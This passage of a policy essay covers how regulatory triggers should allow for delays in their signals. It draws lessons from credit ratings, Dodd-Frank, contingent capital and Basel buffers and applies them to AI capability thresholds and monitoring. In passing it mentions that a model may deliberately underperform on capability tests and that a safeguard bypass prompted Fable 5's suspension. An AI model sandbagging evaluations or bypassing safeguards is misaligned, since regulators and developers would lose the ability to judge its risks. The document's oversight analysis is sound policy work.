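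So much depended on Enron's rating that senior bankers tried to influence it. On the morning of November 8, the chief executive of J.P. Morgan Chase and a senior Citigroup executive telephoned Moody's. The manager responsible for the rating had never heard from such senior bankers about a rating before. That afternoon, J.P. Morgan Chase offered Enron another $250 million, and Dynegy agreed to remove the exit clauses that worried Moody's. Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary then at Citigroup, asked a Treasury official about contacting the rating agencies, and the official refused.

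The Senate committee's staff concluded that new information, not improper pressure, led Moody's to reverse its decision. That is plausible, since the money and the new terms did make the merger more likely. But the episode shows that when a rating would have severe consequences, a borrower and its banks have a strong incentive to find reasons to delay it. Without the reversal, the junk rating would have come 24 days before the bankruptcy instead of four, though it might have brought the bankruptcy forward.

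### Taking ratings out of the rules

US regulators had also tied rules to credit ratings, much as Enron's contracts did. They used ratings to set investment standards and bank capital requirements, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Replacing Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016). When many institutions have to sell a security once it falls to the same rating, a downgrade pushes its price down even if everyone already knew the bad news. Altman and Rijken warned that such forced sales could lead to a credit crunch.

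A worse problem emerged in the financial crisis of 2007–09, when many highly rated securities lost much of their value. In response, Congress included section 939A in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The section gave federal agencies a year to find every regulation that relied on ratings, and required them to replace those references with their own standards of creditworthiness (OCC, *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings in the Regulations*, 2012).

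The Office of Financial Research's *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016) identifies three kinds of replacement and finds difficulties with each:

- **Definitions.** A rule can require a low risk of default instead of a particular rating. Two banks may then judge the same bond differently.
- **Models.** A regulator can prescribe a formula for credit risk. It treats everyone alike but can miss whatever its designers left out.
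- **Other third parties.** A regulator can hire a different outside firm to set the standard, but it then depends on that firm's judgment.

Regulators had a year to find the references to credit ratings in their rules, but replacing them took far longer. HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule* reported that section 939A, 24 lines in an 848-page law, was holding up international rules on bank capital because those rules used ratings. In June 2023, almost thirteen years after the act, the Securities and Exchange Commission was still removing references. Commissioner Peirce (2023) supported the change as a broadly reasonable approach in *Statement on Final Rule to Implement Section 939A(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act*. Commissioner Lizarraga (2023) explained that the new standard relied on credit risk models and was meant to limit evasion and manipulation.

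*Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) notes that it is hard to find an alternative to ratings that everyone accepts. Private bond agreements and international bank rules still refer to ratings, so forced selling has not disappeared.

It is also unclear whether the reform improved the ratings. Hasan and colleagues found that market prices added less information to official ratings after Dodd-Frank, which is consistent with the agencies' ratings having improved. They cite two earlier studies, one of which found that ratings became more accurate and timely after the crisis, while the other found no evidence that the act had made them more accurate. Even if the ratings clearly improved, it would be hard to attribute this to section 939A, because the same law increased the agencies' legal liability and created an office to monitor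 them.

### When the rule changes the price

Regulators could avoid slow ratings by acting on market prices, but a price also reflects what traders expect the regulator to do. Suppose a bank is worth 60 without government help and 90 with it, and the government helps any bank whose market price is below 80. If traders expect help, they will pay 90, but at that price the government doesn't help and the bank is worth only 60. If they expect no help, they will pay 60, but then the government helps and the bank is worth 90. No price can match the bank's value, because any price below 80 makes it worth 90 and any price of 80 or more leaves it worth 60.

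The government could try helping only some of the time. If a price of exactly 80 brought help with probability two-thirds, the bank would be worth

60 + 2/3 × 30 = 80,

and the price would be right. But a stronger bank, worth 70 without help and 100 with it, would also trade at 80 if its chance of help were one-third. The government could not tell from the price which bank was weaker, or which probability to use.

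In a general analysis of this problem, *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2010) found that prices adjust to reflect their use by regulators and may then reveal less, so a regulator needs information of its own to interpret them. If bank examiners already know that the first bank is worth between 50 and 70 without help, they can infer from a price of 90 that traders expect a rescue. A regulator without that information might take the same price as a sign of health. In the abstract of an earlier version, Goldstein, Bond and Prescott conclude that price-based rules are feasible only when the market doesn't know too much more than the regulator.

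Intervention can also discourage traders from uncovering problems. A trader who discovers that a bank is weak normally profits by selling its shares before others find out. If the falling price prompts a rescue that lifts the shares again, the trader may lose money and has less reason to investigate the next bank. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014) covers a related subject.

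### Bonds that convert when a share price falls

The same difficulty affects contingent capital, a bond that turns into shares when a bank weakens. Conversion cancels the bank's debt to the bondholders just when the bank needs relief. Some economists proposed using the bank's share price as the trigger because it reacts faster than its accounts.

Suppose a bank has ten shares and one such bond, on which it owes 10. The bond converts if the share price falls below 5. The bank's value in the table is what remains after it has paid all its debts except the bond.

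| New shares for the bondholder | Bank's value | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Consistent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 5.60 | 3.30 | Either |
| 1 | 58 | 4.80 | 5.27 | Neither |
| 2 | 66 | 5.60 | 5.50 | No conversion |
| 2 | 58 | 4.80 | 4.83 | Conversion |

With ten new shares, conversion hurts existing shareholders so much that expecting it can cause it. If traders expect no conversion, they pay 5.60, which is above the trigger price of 5, and the bond does not convert. If they expect conversion, they pay 3.30 and it does. The bondholder would then own shares worth 33 instead of being owed 10, and so has a strong incentive to push the price below 5. With one new share, conversion helps shareholders so much that the price has no consistent level, as in the bank-rescue example. Each bank value in the table leads to one outcome only with two new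 shares, which are worth exactly 10 at the trigger price.

In *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, Sundaresan and Wang (2015) reached a similar conclusion for markets that trade over time. They argued that such a bond has a single consistent set of prices only if nobody expects conversion to transfer value between shareholders and bondholders. That condition would remove one of the bond's attractions, because conversion could no longer penalise managers for taking excessive risks.

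Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error that invalidates Sundaresan and Wang's first theorem. They also built a model within the same framework that gives exact prices for the shares and the bond. Sundaresan and Wang's proof of the strict condition therefore doesn't hold, but the simple examples still show how a badly designed trigger can fail.

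McDonald (2009), in *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger*, proposed a second safeguard. The bond would convert only if both the bank's share price and an index of financial companies had fallen far enough. Manipulators would find a whole index much harder to push down than one share. But the bond would give no relief to a bank that got into trouble while the rest of the industry was healthy.

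### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The incentives carry over fairly well to AI. If a legal threshold depended on an outside rating of AI models, developers would have the same reasons as Enron's bankers to press for a delay, and the organisation producing the rating would have a reason to avoid changes it might have to reverse. A rule tied to a market price could also affect the price itself. If a regulator blocked a model's release whenever a prediction market put the chance of release above 70%, traders would account for the block and the price could not stay high. A benchmark score for a finished model avoids this problem, because restricting the model doesn't change what it can do.

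The case for waiting is weaker in AI. A company's finances often recover, so a rating agency that ignores a temporary decline may turn out to be right. A dangerous capability doesn't usually go away once a developer has built a model that has it, though waiting can still reveal that a test result was wrong.

The biggest difference is that credit signals can be checked against defaults. Researchers can compare decades of ratings and prices with whether borrowers paid, and count both missed defaults and false alarms. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities have few agreed outcomes to be checked against. If a test suggests that a model could help with a serious attack and none follows, the test may have been wrong, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Credit ratings were hard to replace even with thousands of defaults to learn from, and an AI regulator choosing between a slow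 signal and a fast one has far less evidence about which to trust.

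## How should a threshold allow for the delay of its signal?

How far a threshold should sit below the level that is actually dangerous depends on how fast capability grows, how long the response takes and how wrong the measurement might be:

trigger level = danger level − growth rate × (measurement delay + decision delay + action delay) − allowance for error.

Suppose frontier models gain 2 index points a month. Testers need 1 month to produce a score, the regulator needs 3 months to decide, and the developer needs 4 months to build safeguards. Models gain 16 points in those 8 months. If scores have a standard error of 2 points, a model's true capability exceeds its score by more than 3.3 points (1.645 × 2) only 5% of the time. The trigger should therefore be about 19 points (16 + 3.3) below the danger level. If growth doubles to 4 points a month, the gap should be about 35 points.

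The growth term is included because the developer trains stronger models while officials deliberate, and safeguards have to be ready for those models. The finished model itself does not gain the 16 points. The single month for measurement assumes that testers get each model as soon as it exists. Testers for a public index have to wait for access, and a three-month wait would add another 6 points.

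### Choosing a growth rate

The table uses the same delays and standard error and changes only the growth rate. The rows for Anthropic are based on the assumption that a point on its internal index equals a point on Epoch AI's.

| Growth rate | Points a month | Gap below the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| Public frontier, August 2025 to October 2026 | 1.2 | 13 |
| The example above | 2.0 | 19 |
| Anthropic's internal index, METR's central estimate | 2.4 | 23 |
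| The same index, top of METR's 95% interval | 3.5 | 31 |
| The example with growth doubled | 4.0 | 35 |

The choice of models also affects the result. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The difference arises because either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. With the same baseline, the lower figure would reduce the gap from 23 points to 17.

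A rule should use the growth rate of the index that its threshold refers to, because growth rates can differ between indices. In April, Epoch AI compared the trend for reasoning models with the trend for earlier models on four measures. On three, the newer trend was roughly two to three times as fast, though several curves fitted almost equally well and Epoch AI could not settle on one rate. The fourth, built from the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration.

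If a law fixed the gap at 19 points and growth then doubled, models would cover it in just under five months, and the safeguards would arrive about three months too late. Ho and colleagues needed two to three months of simulated data to detect a doubling, and amending the law would take even longer.

A cautious regulator can include uncertainty about growth in the allowance for error. If the monthly rate has a standard error of half a point, that becomes 4 points over eight months, and the combined allowance is

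1.645 × √(2² + 4²) = 7.4 points

instead of 3.3. The gap then grows from 19 points to about 23. Progress also comes in steps. If a developer's models improve by 8 points at a time, the first one above the trigger may already be almost 8 points above it, which uses up four of the eight months.

Shortening the delays is usually the better remedy. Each month removed narrows the gap by 2 points, or by 4 if growth doubles, while halving the standard error of the score narrows it by less than 2.

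### Nobody knows the danger level

The formula also needs a danger level in index points, and no developer or government has published one. Companies describe dangerous abilities in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy gave a fairly precise numerical definition for only one threshold, on AI research, and did not indicate how the company would measure it.

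Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a method in which developers set a buffer, measured in effective compute or months, and then decide which test results would show that a model is still that far from the threshold. This avoids converting abilities into points, but someone still has to judge which results show that a model is, for example, eight months away.

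*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing within a margin of the critical level as well as at it, and agreeing on the level before testing starts. For example, METR's figure for one indicator of Anthropic's AI research threshold was 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2. With a standard error of only 0.1, an allowance for error would have put the trigger at about 1.84, which the figure would have clearly exceeded.

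### A precedent from banking

Bank regulators have already set a threshold that allows for a delay. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) covers extra capital that banks build up during credit booms. Authorities compare private debt, as a share of national output, with its long-term trend. Banks get a year to raise the capital, so the committee wanted the indicator to pass its lower threshold at least two to three years before a crisis, and set that threshold at two percentage points above trend.

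In Britain, the gap passed that level in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the country's banking crisis began. In Germany, the ratio was more than eight points below trend in the year before the 2007 crisis, which came from banks' exposure to other countries. The indicator would also have triggered a requirement for extra capital in Germany in the late 1990s. The committee classed that period as normal, although German banks ran into serious trouble a few years later.

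The committee therefore expects authorities to use the indicator as a starting point and apply their own judgment. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many criticisms of the indicator but defends it as a robust single measure of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises. AI regulators have no comparable history to use when setting thresholds.

### The price of acting early

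A 19-point gap is large on the ECI. If the danger level were 166, Claude Fable 5.1's score in October, the trigger would be 147, below GPT-5's score. A 35-point gap would put the trigger at 131, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. Most of the models above the trigger would still be below the level the regulator defined as dangerous.

Smaller developers would also reach the trigger eventually, even if they were never close to the frontier. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, discuss the same trade-off for compute thresholds. A threshold below the frontier gives a large "margin of safety" but is the most likely to burden companies whose models turn out to be harmless, and regulators have to check all those companies' reports. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls such a threshold the most cautious option and warns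 of unnecessary burdens.

Regulators can lower the cost by increasing the duties in stages. Under the Basel rule, the extra capital rises steadily from nothing at two points above trend to its maximum at ten. An AI rule could require a report and a plan at 19 points below the danger level, outside tests at 12 and finished safeguards at 3. The developer would still have its full eight months' warning, but a company whose models stopped improving before the later stages would avoid the most expensive duties. Smaller steps also give a developer less reason to hold its score just below a threshold.

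### Why a noisy alarm should open an inquiry

Fast signals such as market prices and provisional ratings could shorten the measurement delay, but they raise more false alarms. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of the months in which a model crosses a threshold and also sounds in 10% of other months. If a crossing happens in one month out of twenty, 1,000 months would look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
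|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No crossing | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (about 32%) are genuine. The alarm is still useful, because it raises the chance of a crossing from 5% to 32%, and a month without an alarm lowers it to 0.6%. But a regulator who imposed a duty after every alarm would do so wrongly in about two cases out of three.

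Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome the duty is. If 32% of alarms are genuine, acting on one is worthwhile when the benefit in a genuine case is more than 2.1 times the harm in a false one (0.68 / 0.32). An inquiry that takes a few weeks of staff time would easily qualify. Blocking a release might also qualify if the danger were catastrophic, but the regulator can usually do better by testing again. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first, 81% of the cases that fail both tests are genuine.

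That independence is hard to get. A price that follows Arena's leaderboard is nearly the same signal as the leaderboard, so agreement between them adds little information. Requiring two alarms also raises the share of missed crossings from 10% to 19%, so the regulator still needs to run routine tests even when there is no alarm.

The same alarm is more likely to be genuine as models approach the threshold. If the chance of a crossing in a given month is one in four, 75% of alarms are genuine. This is another reason for stricter duties near the danger level and lighter ones further away.

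### When to test

The wait for the next scheduled test is part of the measurement delay. If tests are six months apart, a model can cross the trigger the day after one, and at 2 points a month the wait can widen the gap by as much as 12 points. Fixed dates are easy to enforce and plan for, but they don't change when progress speeds up.

A rule can instead require a test after a set increase in compute, as Anthropic's earlier policy did with its fourfold rule. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, it takes 3.8 months, so tests become more frequent without anyone amending the rule. The weakness is that effective compute depends partly on the developer's own estimate of how much training methods have improved. Improvements after the main training run can also make a model more capable without much extra compute. Heim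 and Koessler suggest retesting improved versions periodically and whenever they amount to a new model family. Requiring a test on a fixed date or after a set increase, whichever comes sooner, would address both problems with fairly little effort.

### Two-stage triggers

Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures should lead only to cheap, provisional requirements, and that better measures of risk can justify expensive requirements. Regulators would therefore use training compute to choose which models to examine more closely, and then test those models' capabilities to decide which safeguards they need. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency makes a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their risks once they average 45 million monthly users in the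 EU.

A compute filter used as the first stage can miss an efficient model such as DeepSeek's R1, which would then never reach the second stage. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about a factor of ten, to allow for better ways of improving a model after its main training run. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, more efficient training would use up a tenfold buffer in about 15 months.

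The margin also has to include the time the second stage takes. Two-stage rules work best when the first stage triggers early enough for the tests to finish before anyone needs the safeguards.

### Duties first, proof later

With a provisional designation, duties begin at the first signal and the regulator decides afterwards whether they should continue. This removes the decision delay from the formula. In the example, it reduces the total delay from eight months to five and the gap from 19 points to 13.

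The EU's AI Act already allows something close to this, because a provider can try to rebut the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler support that option because compute is a crude measure, and they think a provider that succeeds should be able to drop precautions it has already taken.

Provisional duties place the burden of a mistake on the developer. If the signal is as noisy as the alarm described above, two out of three designations will be wrong. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, especially if the available tests are saturated or the model may be deliberately underperforming on them. Provisional duties should therefore be easy for a developer to reverse, such as tighter security for the model's weights. The regulator should also have a deadline for establishing whether a duty is necessary, because otherwise it could last for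 years without anyone having done so.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A relative threshold covers every model within a set distance of the most advanced one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast how many new models such a threshold would cover each year from 2025 to 2028.

| Training compute compared with the largest model | New models a year, median forecast |
|---|---|
| At least about a third | 6–8 |
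| At least a tenth | 14–16 |
| At least about a thirtieth | 20–24 |

These numbers stay almost constant, which would help a regulator with a fixed staff, whereas the number above a fixed threshold rises as training budgets grow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 FLOP threshold as intended to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems.

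A dangerous model doesn't become safe when somebody builds a better one. Suppose a rule covers models within 10 index points of the leader, and models become dangerous at 160. When the leader reaches 171, a model at 160 falls outside the rule, though its abilities haven't changed. At the recent pace of the public frontier, the leader would go from 160 to 171 in just over nine months. Society may have adapted by then, for example by fixing the software flaws the model could exploit, but a rule shouldn't assume so. A relative threshold is therefore better for deciding where to send inspectors than for deciding when safeguards can end.

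It also requires knowing where the frontier is. If the most capable model is internal and no outsider knows its score, the regulator will measure every distance from the wrong model.

### Thresholds that expire

Lawmakers can give a threshold an end date, after which it lapses unless they renew it. This suits a threshold based on a single benchmark, since most recent tests stay informative for only a year or two. An end date also means that those who want to keep an outdated number must act to renew it.

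But a threshold could lapse while AI progress was accelerating because a deadlocked legislature failed to renew it, and a developer could delay a release until after the end date. A safer version would let the number expire but keep the duty, and a fallback such as a compute threshold would apply until officials chose a new number.

Duties on an individual model could expire too. Under the Basel Committee's rules, authorities announce increases in the capital requirement up to 12 months ahead, but reductions take effect immediately because banks need the capital as soon as a crisis starts. For AI, it makes more sense to impose duties quickly and lift them slowly, since the danger usually lasts as long as the model exists.

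### Duties before release

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so a rule can require notice and security measures before there is a model to test. If a developer gives notice three months before training ends, the three-month decision is complete when the model is finished, and only the four months of work on safeguards remain. At 2 points a month, the growth term falls from 16 points to 8.

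However, compute predicts an index score only roughly. If the standard error is 5 points instead of 2, the allowance for error rises to 8.2 and the total gap is 16 points, only slightly less than the original 19. An early, imprecise signal is most useful when progress is fast. If growth doubles, the gap is 24 points instead of 35.

Under the EU's code of practice, developers run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points early on and complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A model that stays inside the company might never reach the full assessment, so a rule also needs a trigger based on internal use.

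*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further, proposing that only developers who accept oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. Access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. These rules would make it harder to train a model in secret, but they would give a government power over research on the basis of a forecast, and developers who need less compute could still avoid them.

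### When the response removes the signal

Claude Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026 exposed a problem with tying rules to leaderboards or prices, since the response can remove the model that the signal depends on. Two days after the suspension, Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket, showed a 14% chance that Fable 5 would be the best model on June 20. Traders could also bet on whether the model would return for US customers by July 1, and a Struct page shows that contract at 71%.

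Neither price is good evidence of what Fable 5 could do. The first may have reflected doubts about whether Arena would keep an inaccessible model on its board. The second was largely a forecast of whether the government would lift the order, so an official who used it to help make that decision would have been relying on traders' guesses about what officials would do.

Enforcing a leaderboard rule could end the duties it imposes. For example, duties might apply only while the best public model scores above 165. If the government forces the only such model off the market, the top public score drops and the duties end, although the company still has the weights. Once duties begin, they should therefore continue until officials formally lift them.

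The order apparently had nothing to do with a public score. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, but that the company understood it to be about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known software flaws, and argued that other public models could find them without any bypass. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. A capability index could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the safeguards.

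### What the rule must fix in writing

If a law or policy cites an outside index, its text has to answer several questions that the index's publisher may answer differently from year to year:

- Which version of the model counts? *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or the weaker Opus 4.8 had answered them. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to another model was 100%. The rule should specify whether it covers the model with its safeguards or without them, and a rule about capability should normally choose the latter.
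- Which settings count? The text should fix the reasoning effort, the tools, the number of attempts and whether the best or the typical result applies. Otherwise the developer can choose the settings that suit it.
- Which board and which moment? Because Kalshi and Polymarket check Arena's leaderboard at different hours, a new leader in between could change one result without changing the other, as DeFi Rate warns. A legal duty should depend on an average over several weeks instead of a single reading.
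- What happens after a revision? In October 2025, Arena narrowed its definition of a coding prompt and applied the new definition to old votes. It has also renamed models and discontinued a category of votes. The rule could use the value published on a fixed date and treat a later revision as grounds for review, without automatically starting or ending a duty.
- What if the source closes? A safety duty can't wait for a leaderboard to return, as a bet can. The text should name a substitute and keep existing duties in force until the substitute is ready.

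Revisions matter less when an index only guides a decision. The Basel Committee acknowledges that statistical offices revise credit and output figures. It doesn't consider this a serious obstacle, because its indicator is only a starting point and authorities can allow for later changes.

### The case for direct access

Some people would argue that no public signal should trigger legal duties. Public signals rarely measure the specific danger a law addresses, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that regulators have no reliable way to find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do.

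*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to any thresholds on models, even ones that adjust over time, because the frontier moves quickly. It proposes regulating the companies instead, including all their models, public or internal, and their research and security practices.

METR's study of Anthropic suggests what direct access would involve. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. Their work produced evidence that no leaderboard could have supplied. At that rate, fifteen people could watch six companies all year. That is a small staff for a government, though few people have the necessary skills and the companies would have to cooperate.

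METR's access did not remove the uncertainty or all of the delay. It published its results 85 days after the work began. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. A regulator with legal powers could demand more access than METR had, but it could not require the company to be more certain about the evidence than it is.

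Relying only on inspectors' judgment also has a drawback, because without a number in the rule, officials can keep postponing a difficult decision and a company can lobby them to do so. With a fixed trigger, officials must at least explain in public why they are not acting.

The argument for direct access is convincing when a regulator must decide whether a particular model is dangerous enough to need costly safeguards, but it doesn't explain how the regulator would know which companies to inspect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. A compute threshold is good enough for choosing whom to inspect, and inspectors can then use public scores and prices to decide when to arrive early. These signals matter most for developers in other countries, where a regulator may have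 no right of entry and has to start with whatever is public.
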